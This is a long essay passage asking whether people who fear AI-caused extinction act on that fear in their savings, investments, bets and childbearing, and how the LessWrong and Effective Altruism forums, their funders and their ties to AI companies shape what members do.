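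Lower thresholds avoid this problem but have others. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of how to act under risk has at least one of three unattractive features. It may require people to risk something excellent for a minute chance of something vastly better. It may allow them to pass up enormous gains to avoid a minute extra risk. Or it may rank one option above a second and the second above a third without ranking the first above the third. So the accountant cannot use a formula to determine exactly when a chance is too small to matter.

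The evidence is the weaker point in the accountant's reasoning. Traffic engineers can compare crashes with and without seatbelts, but there is no comparable data on human extinction. The estimate of one in a million could be a thousand times too high or have the wrong sign, and multiplying it by 100 trillion lives multiplies the error too. This uncertainty is a good reason not to resign because of one calculation. It is also a reason to spend some evenings finding out which projects work, since with a p(doom) of 10% the answer could matter more than anything else the accountant learns.

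## What personal choices reveal about belief

The way people who fear AI behave is evidence of what they think, whatever morality requires of them. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people believe or want from what they do. If someone warns friends that a restaurant is dangerous but eats there every week, the meals are better evidence of what that person believes than the warning is. Sceptics reason the same way about people who say that AI may kill everyone, yet pay into pensions, raise children and decline to bet on it.

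### Why the sceptics have a case

A 30-year-old who puts a tenth of their salary into a pension gives up things they would enjoy now for money they will hardly touch for three decades. Posting a p(doom) of 50% on a forum requires no such sacrifice and may win them some respect there. When the two conflict, the choice that required a sacrifice is usually the better guide to what the person believes.

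The conflict between stated belief and behavior is clearest in people who sound certain. The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor say, in an entertaining festival talk, that there was about a 99% chance that AI would make humans extinct within ten years or so. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the questions, and Bloom suspected that his views had no effect on how he lived.

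People who expect to die early often change their plans. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, collected some of the evidence in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that during the Cold War, Americans saved less if they thought nuclear war was more likely. A sincere fear of AI should therefore affect a person's finances, though how much depends on the size of the fear.

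### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen has for years asked people who fear AI why they don't bet against the stock market. He did so most recently in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), replying to the science writer Tom Chivers. Chivers thinks AI will probably boost the economy enormously, but sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second.

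Cowen replies that worriers can keep their ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options, which pay only if the market falls far below its current level. He thinks most bad scenarios pass through a stage of visible catastrophe, when the owner could sell the puts at a profit well before everyone dies. Few worriers buy them, and he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to turn out so badly.

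Whether the puts are a good purchase depends on how likely doom is and how much warning comes first. Suppose a put returns $50 for each dollar spent if the market collapses. Suppose also that ordinary crashes alone return 40 cents on the dollar on average, because sellers charge heavily for this kind of insurance. If *d* is the yearly chance of a fatal AI disaster, and *w* is the share of such disasters that begin with a crash while money is still useful, the average return on a dollar is 0.40 + 50*dw*. With these invented prices, the results are:

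| Chance of doom within ten years | Share of disasters with a useful warning | Average return on each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | $0.92 |
| 10% | A quarter | $0.53 |
| 50% | A quarter | $1.24 |
| 50% | One in twenty | $0.57 |

On these numbers, puts make money on average for someone who thinks doom is as likely as not and expects it to unfold slowly, but lose money for someone with Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% in a decade. People buy home insurance even though it loses them money on average, because a payout after a fire is worth more to them than the premiums. But it is hard to say what a payout would be worth during an AI takeover. Cowen's challenge is therefore fair to people who expect a slow collapse and have a plan for the money, but much weaker against everyone else.

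In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen reports that several believers at a conference in Berkeley told him they expected no warning at all, because a superintelligence would hide its intentions. He replied that they were in effect predicting that no further evidence or argument would persuade even one more investor, and he took this as a sign that their case was weak.

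An investor who became convinced of the risk would not necessarily sell, because someone who expects AI companies to prosper until the last day does better by holding their shares. One reader of the essay by Chow and colleagues imagined that, a week before the end, the shrewdest bond traders would take time off to be with their families rather than place a trade that pays only if they are dead. Such beliefs can therefore spread widely without moving prices, as they may have done after Coxon's resignation.

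AI share prices could still fall if alarm led to regulation. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, describes a drop in AI shares in the week of the November midterm elections, as investors worried about tighter rules for datacentres. Someone who fears AI but expects campaigners to succeed could bet against AI companies and expect to be alive to spend the profit. The bet would show that they trust the campaign to succeed, but not how likely they think doom would be without it.

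Most people who worry about AI risk and invest on their beliefs bet on AI succeeding. According to Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk*, the two usual answers to Cowen are that believers bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and got rich, and that nobody can trade on something so unforeseeable. The journalist Matthew Yglesias gives a version of the first answer in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), recalling that the investment advice he got from safety advocates was mostly bullish and that buying Nvidia paid off well. Their central claim is that AI will transform the world, with some chance that it also kills everyone, and the transformation matters more to an investor. Yglesias concludes that the opposing market view is that AI is a bubble.

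Cowen dismisses such purchases as easy bets, because a person can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. He has a point. An optimist would have bought Nvidia too, so the purchase shows that a person took AI seriously before most investors did, but not that they feared it. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the safety view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

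### What interest rates reveal

Bond prices allow a test that doesn't rely on what anyone says. In a formal version of their essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that hopes and fears about AI should both raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be very rich. With less money available to lend, borrowers have to pay more for it. A standard formula expresses this as

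*r* = ρ + σ*g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including the chance that they won't live to see it), *g* is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for an AI explosion, implies 31%.

At the end of 2022, the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting AI timelines of ten years or less. Either the investors were right, or people who believed in short timelines could profit by borrowing cheaply and betting that rates would rise.

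The argument from bond prices is mainly a reason to think that believers are wrong, because a bond's price reflects the views of the people with the most money to invest, and few of them work on AI safety. The argument is evidence of insincerity only for believers who could have profited by trading on their belief and didn't.

Anyone who did bet on higher rates would have won. The ten-year real rate, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, had reached 2.91% by 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Four days later it was 2.95%, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). A ten-year inflation-linked bond priced to yield 1.6% loses about 12% of its value if its yield suddenly rises to 2.95%.

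But the bet may have paid off for reasons unrelated to fear of extinction. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, confirms that most of this year's rise in ten-year rates up to September was in real rates, so inflation fears explain little of it. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that investors mostly blame heavy borrowing by governments and by companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. These companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by August, double their total for 2025. Brooks blames government deficits alone, because the longest-term rates did not fall when AI shares did. Cowen had predicted that an AI boom would push real rates up for a considerable time.

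It also takes a great deal of fear to move interest rates visibly. In the formula, a yearly risk of extinction adds its own size to ρ. Great abundance has the same effect on bondholders as extinction, because an extra dollar would be almost worthless to them either way. Spreading each risk evenly over the years gives these increases:

| What investors expect on average | Points added to the real rate |
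|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction within 30 years | 0.4 |
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 1.1 |
| 10% chance of extinction and 40% chance of abundance within 30 years | 2.3 |
| 50% chance of extinction within ten years | 6.9 |
| 95% chance of extinction within ten years | 30 |

The ten-year real rate rose by 1.06 percentage points over the past year, and economists disagree about why. If investors widely believed in a 10% risk over 30 years, the effect on rates would be too small to distinguish from the effects of other causes. Low rates are good evidence that investors do not share Yudkowsky's p(doom), at least for the next decade, and fairly good evidence that they don't expect a sudden end to scarcity. They are much weaker evidence about whether investors hold a moderate p(doom).

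Investors seem to respond to AI news, though in an unexpected direction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus took the release as a sign of faster progress. In the simplest model, the average release would have lowered either investors' expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual probability they gave to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

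That reading is odd enough to cast doubt on the model. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which people differ in how much they gain from AI. In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether falling yields mean that investors have lost faith in AI. Andrews and Farboodi mention one alternative, that faster AI progress improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer.

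The growth half of the formula has a further weakness. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can bring new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones, and someone who expects to be able to buy an extra 50 years of healthy life has good reason to save some money.

### A bet that is really a loan

Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky arranged their bet so that the sceptic paid first. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here at the start of 2030.

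For Yudkowsky, the bet with Caplan works like a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. A believer who wants to spend more before the end can usually get the money more cheaply, for example by selling inflation-linked bonds and giving up only about 3% a year. Borrowing from Caplan makes sense only for someone who has already spent their savings or wants the publicity.

The sceptic also risks not being repaid, since a believer who takes the bet seriously may have nothing left in 2030. A believer who sets aside $200 to repay the debt gains nothing from the $100. Declining such a bet is therefore almost no evidence of disbelief. What people do with their own savings is better evidence of what they believe.

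### How much a believer should save

Suppose a person earns money in the first half of adult life and lives on savings in the second. With probability *p*, AI kills everyone before the second half begins. The person saves a share *s* of their earnings and spends the rest. With logarithmic utility, under which doubling what someone spends always adds the same amount to their well-being, and no other discounting, they choose *s* to maximise

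ln(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) ln *s*.

At the best choice, moving another dollar into savings costs as much well-being now as it is expected to add later:

1/(1 − *s*) = (1 − *p*)/*s*, which gives *s* = (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*).

| Chance of not reaching the second period | Share of earnings saved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% |

The 50% starting point is high because the two periods are equally long and the person has no state pension. More importantly, the share falls slowly as p(doom) rises. A person with a p(doom) of 10% should save about a twentieth less than someone who sees no danger, a difference friends would never notice. Even at 30%, the cut is under a fifth. Saving looks absurd only when doom is nearly certain.

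One LessWrong commenter defended saving for retirement despite a high risk of disaster by comparing it to a card game, in which a losing player plans for the few cards that could still win. Someone who sees a 95% chance of disaster should plan for the other 5%, when they would want the money. This justifies a small pension, but the table suggests saving only about a tenth of the usual amount, so the argument does not answer sceptics who doubt a person who claims 95% and saves normally.

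What the person expects if they survive matters as much as *p*. Suppose they would normally earn half as much in the second period as in the first. With no risk of doom, they should save 25% of their first-period earnings. If they come to believe that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise take their job, this fear should raise their saving to 41%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an earlier paper by Maresca, adds a competitive motive. If each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, households have a reason to build up wealth beforehand.

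Someone who expects all survivors to be very rich should save less, or even borrow. An observer can therefore infer little about p(doom) from a pension contribution without also knowing what the saver expects if things go well. American retirement accounts are an even weaker signal, because savers can often withdraw some of the money early and get tax advantages in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows how much a sceptic should conclude from seeing someone save for retirement. Suppose the sceptic starts out 70% sure that a person with a moderate p(doom) is sincere, and that 80% of sincere people with that view pay into a pension, compared with 85% of insincere people. Learning that the person pays in should lower the sceptic's confidence only to 69%. If the person instead claims to be nearly certain of doom, and only 20% of sincere people with that belief would save, confidence should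 fall to 35%.

The stated number may also be less precise than these calculations assume. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, although almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug. Someone who says 10% because they have no idea may reasonably leave their pension alone. But if they use the figure to argue for a particular law or budget, critics can fairly ask how firmly they believe it.

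### What believers say they do

A few prominent believers behave as the table predicts. The Atlantic reported in August 2025 that Soares puts nothing into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that by the time he could draw on retirement savings he expects everything to be fully automated, "if we're around". His remark shows that a person might stop saving out of either hope or fear.

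Less prominent people describe a wide range of choices on the forums. One writer recalled an alignment researcher saying in 2022 that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension. In reply, several readers said they still contributed, and one joked that people who work on catastrophic risks could think of their pension as a performance bonus. An Australian said the latest models from Google and OpenAI had made long timelines harder to believe, and regretted every dollar already paid into a pension. Another reader kept saving but also took antidepressants, changed careers, threw more parties and donated only to existential risk work.

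*Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025), a forum post from February 2025, got three replies, none of which described a dramatic change. A university teacher who thought the risk was high was happy with their family and job and would carry on, though their parents owned four houses in a Swedish forest in case of an apocalypse. Another reader thought "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years.

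Having children is a bigger commitment than paying into a pension, but it is harder to infer beliefs from it. One person who had worked at MIRI for about four years, and considered themselves among the most pessimistic forecasters anywhere, said in a LessWrong discussion that they were having a child that year. They were almost offended by the suggestion that a childhood is worth less without a long future. Other parents pointed out that for most of history, people had children knowing that many children would die young.

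Having a child is consistent with a high p(doom) if a short, happy life is worth living, as many parents think it is. Timelines may matter more than p(doom) to this decision, since the hardest years of parenthood come first. The MIRI employee accepted that someone who sees a substantial chance of disaster within two years has a solid reason not to spend those years pregnant or with a baby. Another parent in the discussion had decided against a second child after their timelines shortened, partly because having one would have interfered with work on AI risk.

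These anecdotes come from people who chose to talk about themselves. People who changed nothing had little to post, and some who changed everything may have left the forums. The anecdotes show that some believers make sacrifices to act on their beliefs, but not how many do.

### What surveys can add

Surveys have measured beliefs about AI risk much better than conduct. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field shared their answers to a survey before a summit on existential security. Their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033. A 2021 survey of about 75 researchers in AI safety and governance found a lower median of 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and a mean of 23%, but its question was worded differently.

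In the two-period model, even someone who expected all of that 25% risk to fall before retirement, and took it to be a risk of everybody dying, should only cut the share they save from 50% to 43%. Most of the field's leaders could therefore have ordinary-looking finances and still be acting consistently with their beliefs. Many of them have also built their careers around the danger, which is a much bigger change than saving less for retirement. That is better evidence of sincerity, although a career in a well-funded field also brings a salary and status.

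AI researchers in general are harder to defend. In the AI Impacts survey from the autumn of 2023, about 40% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The organisers had invited the 2,778 respondents because they had published at leading AI conferences, so many of those who acknowledged a serious risk had been advancing the technology. Some may have worked on harmless applications, and others may have given their estimate little thought. But some may be increasing the danger, unlike a safety researcher with a pension.

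None of these surveys asked the same people about their p(doom), pension and plans for children. A good survey would ask about all three, and would include colleagues of the same age and income who think the risk is tiny. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether people who fear AI save 5% less than others, as a moderate p(doom) would imply, or just as much.

### Flying to the climate conference

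People often fail to act on beliefs they clearly hold. Smokers, for example, know that cigarettes kill but keep smoking. In a 2002 review of hundreds of studies, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran found that people's intentions explained only 28% of the variation in their later behavior. Intentions are closer to action than general beliefs are, so the link between a belief about AI and a person's finances is probably even weaker.

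Habit and social pressure explain part of the gap. People who expect to grow old can follow a ready-made plan, with a mortgage, a pension and perhaps school fees. Someone who departs from that plan because they see a 20% chance of catastrophe has to work out their own and then explain it to their family.

Climate researchers are a useful comparison because they know the danger well and can reduce their own contribution to it by flying less. Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 researchers from many countries for a paper published in 2020. Those who studied climate change took about five flights a year, compared with about four for other researchers, though they were also more likely to have tried to fly less or to offset their emissions. Few people would conclude that climate scientists secretly doubt global warming, because their jobs involve fieldwork and distant conferences,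 and one person's decision not to fly makes almost no difference to the climate.

Audiences nevertheless care about personal choices. In online experiments published in 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber had Americans read about a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy. Participants found the researcher less credible, and were less inclined to follow the advice, if the researcher had a large carbon footprint. High energy use at home hurt the researcher's credibility more than flying did. In later work, the same team found that researchers could recover much of their credibility by reducing their footprints.

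An AI safety advocate with a pension is in a different position, because saving does not make AI more dangerous and few advocates tell their audience to stop saving. The closer parallel is a person who warns about AI while helping to build it, as some employees of AI companies do. Attari's results suggest that the public would find them less credible even if they had good reasons to stay.

Changing one's life too visibly can also backfire. One forum writer imagined a sceptical official asking a believer about retirement savings, then backing away on learning that the believer had spent everything on a farewell tour and a bunker full of weapons. Advocates who need to persuade officials therefore have a practical reason to keep some conventional habits, whatever their p(doom), which makes those habits even weaker evidence of what they think.

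### The comparison with doomsday groups

Critics sometimes compare people who fear AI with religious groups that expected the world to end. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, is the best-known account of such a group. Their observers joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer. Some members gave up jobs or possessions. According to the book, the core of the group responded to the failed prophecy by believing more firmly and seeking converts for the first time.

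Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly opened archives. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that it broke up and abandoned its beliefs soon after. The researchers had also interfered heavily. Observers invented psychic messages, and one of the book's authors posed as a spiritual authority within the group. If Kelly is right, critics should not cite this case to predict that AI believers will grow more fervent when their forecasts fail. They would need to look at what believers have done when a date passed.

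A better study of belief and money comes from 2011, when the American radio preacher Harold Camping announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May. Ned Augenblick and three colleagues offered some of Camping's followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, after that date. Nearly all of them took the $5. Members of another church, who expected the world to continue, would wait for modest amounts.

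This was a clear test because the followers were certain of a specific date. Someone who cares only about the average payment should take $5 now over $500 later only if they think the chance of the world ending first is above 99%. Even Bloom's professor, who put that chance at 99% over about ten years, should have waited a few weeks for the $500. Given what most people who fear AI believe, it is unsurprising if they save for a pension, have a child or refuse a bet. Critics who want to show that these people don't act on their beliefs will need a test that can distinguish someone who puts the risk at 10% from someone who puts it at zero.

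## How forums and their funders shape action

Few people work out on their own how a 10% chance of extinction should change their lives. Many who fear AI read the same two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and some also find jobs, friends and funding among the people who post there. Those people are likely to affect what a believer does through what they praise, discourage or pay for.

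### How the forums work

The two forums run on the same software. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the points an author collects are called karma. Karma makes the author's own votes count for more. A newcomer's vote is worth one point, but a member with 1,000 karma can cast a "strong" vote worth six, and a member with 10,000 can cast one worth nine. The front page ranks posts by karma and lowers them as they age, so a post that gets few votes on its first day soon drops off the page.

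Since 2022, readers have also been able to vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Scores vary widely. On *evhub's Shortform* (evhub, 2022), a page of short posts by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the top comment has 564 points and two others have −8.

LessWrong's moderators decide whether a post goes on the front page or stays on its author's personal blog, where fewer people see it. Their guidelines favour posts of lasting interest that aim to explain rather than persuade. The moderators also pick a few posts a week to promote and email to subscribers, screen newcomers' first contributions, and limit how often people with poor recent scores can post. The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators put discussion of the movement itself in a separate section and usually keep party politics off the front page.

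LessWrong allows a post calling people to join a march next Saturday, but the post fails both of the site's tests because it concerns a passing event and tries to persuade. A long analysis of whether marches work passes both tests, so the rules give it a better chance of finding readers.

Other effects that people attribute to the forums have weaker support:

| Claimed effect | Best evidence for it |
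|---|---|
| Established members have more say over what others read | The voting rules |
| The front page favours analysis over calls to action | LessWrong's written guidelines |
| An early upvote attracts more upvotes | An experiment on another site |
| People write more of whatever won them approval | A study of Twitter users |
| Readers judge popular members more generously | Members' impressions |
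| Members stay silent for fear of looking like troublemakers | Members' impressions |

In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave an upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news-sharing site. The first person to read such a comment was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final score was 25% higher on average. William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets and found that users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. LessWrong's members may be harder to sway, but nobody has shown this.

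The last two effects in the table both came up in one discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader asked Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, to highlight that fact in his comment on AI policy, and he did so within the hour. The request still kept gaining karma until the reader asked people to stop upvoting it. One member suspected that comments by people with high karma often keep gaining karma like this. Another agreed that such a bias exists, but thought this comment deserved its score because some members would have been afraid to raise a conflict of interest in public. The forum could easily test for the bias by hiding authors' names from a random half of readers.

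### Norms that restrain and norms that urge

In his 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky warned that people treat political arguments as soldiers, defending every argument on their own side and attacking every one on the other. He advised writers to avoid needless political examples. Many readers drew the broader lesson that politics is a subject for less careful people. Scott Alexander prefers reasoned debate to tactics that work equally well for any cause. That preference also discourages political action, since slogans and crowds work for bad causes too.

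Members also like writers to state precisely how uncertain they are. A post may open with a line on its "epistemic status", which might include how long the author spent on it and how much they would bet on it. This helps readers judge the argument, but it trains people in a style that works badly for protest slogans.

Fear of spreading dangerous information also restrains action. In 2011 Nick Bostrom defined information hazards as risks that arise from spreading true information. MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research by default in 2018, partly for fear that it would help people build dangerous AI. Trying to suppress an idea can instead draw attention to it. In 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post arguing that a future AI might punish people who had not helped to create it, and his ban on discussing the idea made it far more famous. People who believe they hold a dangerous secret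 also have fewer others they can ask to check their reasoning.

Yudkowsky also supplied much of the pressure to act. His *Make an Extraordinary Effort* (2008) argued that trying hard in the usual way tends to produce mediocre results, and that some problems require people to abandon their comfortable routines. In his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry tells Hermione that "heroic responsibility" means the outcome is still her fault if she reports a problem to a teacher who fails to fix it, or if something goes wrong after she has tried her best. Holly Elmore gives PauseAI volunteers almost the opposite advice, which is to contribute a share and stop believing that one person must fix everything.

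A reader who absorbs all of this feels personally responsible for saving the world but distrusts parties, slogans and mass movements, the usual ways of acting together. Such a person could easily decide to do research or attempt some feat alone. This may help explain why the field has about three researchers for every advocate. Nobody has tested that explanation, though, and the field began among programmers and philosophers, who would probably have preferred research anyway.

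### Quiet agreement

In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009), Yudkowsky compared two appeals for money. At his childhood synagogue, members called out their pledges from their seats, and each pledge encouraged the next. When he ran an online appeal for a nonprofit whose supporters were mostly programmers and science fiction fans, people who didn't give explained their reasons in public, while those who gave mostly said nothing or told him privately. Anyone reading the discussion would have thought hardly anybody supported the appeal.

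He blamed a culture that admires people for standing alone against a group and finds it faintly embarrassing to say "I agree". The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Suppose a share *s* of readers support a proposal, each supporter comments with probability *a*, and each opponent comments with probability *d*. The share of comments in favour is then

*sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*d*].

If 80% of readers are in favour and 5% of them comment, the discussion looks like this:

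| Share of opponents who comment | Comments in favour |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 29% |

In the bottom row, a proposal with four-to-one support looks clearly unpopular, so some supporters who would have joined a popular effort will not take part. The sceptical replies to the 2025 hunger strikers may have similarly hidden sympathy for them.

Agreement votes help because they now let supporters show agreement with a click. But an anonymous click takes little effort and commits nobody to act, and someone organising a march needs to know who will come. Yudkowsky advised supporters to say publicly that they agree and that they have given money, even at the risk of sounding like followers.

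A cause can also look more united than it is when members who disagree stay quiet. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a former diplomat who joined effective altruism in the 2010s, complains that outsiders now know the movement for saying that AI will kill everyone. Many members don't believe this, including some who work on AI safety. GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of the movement, estimates that the programmes it recommends have saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children. Olvera thinks much of the movement has stayed quiet while the Trump administration and the press attack it for the views of its loudest minority.

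### What outside researchers found

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known academic study of these communities. It examines how people who care about effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came to form a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The study covers four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

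Their introduction follows an imagined student who joins a university club, reads the forums, chooses a career on the community's advice, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. At each step the same people supply the moral reason to act, the facts that support it and the next thing to do. Someone on that path could have excellent reasons for every choice and still seldom meet an informed person who disagrees.

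This research is qualitative, so it can show how the parts fit together but not how strongly any of them changes what people do. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine rival communities in depth, such as the researchers who study AI's present harms, so the study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. It appeared in a journal issue with a critical purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a passage from the issue arguing that a small group of industrialists constrains what people can say in mainstream computer science.

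Somebody posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong. The post received three comments, none of which discussed the findings. Two were about how hard the text was to read, and in the third, the poster explained that the paper was not theirs.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measures some of the separation between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics. It finds that 83% of co-authorship links connect people on the same side. If two equally large fields mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%. But specialists usually write with others in their own field, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem that safety researchers are unwilling to engage with the other side, and it applies to ethics researchers too.

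Interviews suggest that people inside the field disagree more than outsiders suppose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what would happen with AI and what mistakes their community had made, and told them to give their own views without deferring to others. They named different mistakes. Some complained of insularity and too little independent thought, others complained of support for the leading AI companies, and others of campaigning for a pause. These answers show that the community had not stamped out dissent, though people may tell a friendly interviewer things they would not post.

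Some of the insularity has practical causes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university department could afford, and that doctorates are slow compared with the pace of AI research. People who wanted to study the newest models therefore had reason to build their own institutions or join a company. Recruitment also became a goal in itself. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* describes the "pyramid scheme" argument that a person who brings in two others like themselves has doubled their impact, and warns that if everyone followed it, nobody would do the actual work.

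*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats the concern from Ahmed's study that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes more formal checking, under a code that would require researchers to share their materials so that outsiders could challenge their claims. Such a code would conflict with the norm of secrecy, and somebody would have to decide which results are too dangerous to share.

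### Money, jobs and friendships

Effective altruism and the AI companies developed together. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, many of them effective altruists. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, historically three of the movement's largest funders, were early investors in the company. Anthropic's co-founders have apparently pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

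*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, argues that effective altruists have let their ties to AI companies become too strong, and that they are too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The complaint about handing the future to AI concerns values, and it would stand even if no effective altruist owned shares in an AI company.

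The first depends on how money changes behaviour, and *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* gives the most careful account of that. "Moloch" is Alexander's name for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wants. The post sets out a chain:

1. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority.
2. Some of them therefore joined AI companies, which became enormously valuable and made them rich.
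3. They give some of that wealth to organisations in the movement.
4. Those organisations include some that evaluate or oversee the companies.

Even if donors demand nothing, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic staying in business, such as those that design tests for its models, are well placed to receive their money. Groups that want Anthropic to stop, such as PauseAI, probably won't get much.

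This kind of selection could greatly shift the balance of opinion in the field without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 organisations accept Anthropic's existence and 50 want a halt, and that each year funders renew 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. After five years, about 30 of the first group and four of the second would remain, so the halt's supporters would have fallen from half the field to about an eighth.

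Actual renewal rates are unknown. Most funders refused to support the Center for AI Policy, which fits the pattern, but they may have thought it ineffective. Tallinn is a counterexample, because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. But the effect could grow. If Anthropic's staff and founders ever gave away 1% of a company worth about $1 trillion, their gifts would total $10 billion, more than five times what Manifund expects all the main AI safety funders to give in 2026.

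Shares also affect individuals. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he promised to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A LessWrong reader asked why he would take shares at all, since he might one day judge further training unsafe. Refusing them would have been the cleaner precaution. Carlsmith has since argued publicly for building the means to halt AI, so holding shares has not kept him from speaking out, but nobody can observe what he would have written without them.

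The rewards of AI safety work have also grown, so taking a job in the field no longer proves that a person is sincerely concerned about the risk. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that some employers start technical safety researchers at around $1 million a year, including shares, in an exciting, high-status role. Newcomers today may be just as sincere as early members of MIRI, who gave up better-paid work.

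Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a broader attack. The movement's dominant grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, gave roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health. The article says the money supports a circle of fellowships, think tanks and conferences for people the movement already knows. It argues that AI safety fails two of the movement's own tests, since nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI and a problem that supports a company worth more than $1 trillion is hardly neglected.

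The point about neglect rests on a confusion between building AI and making it safe. Safety work still gets only a tiny fraction of the money. The other point is better, though it is an argument against technical research more than against the whole cause. If researchers cannot find a way to align superintelligence in time, a donor who fears extinction has more reason to fund campaigners and less to fund another laboratory fellowship.

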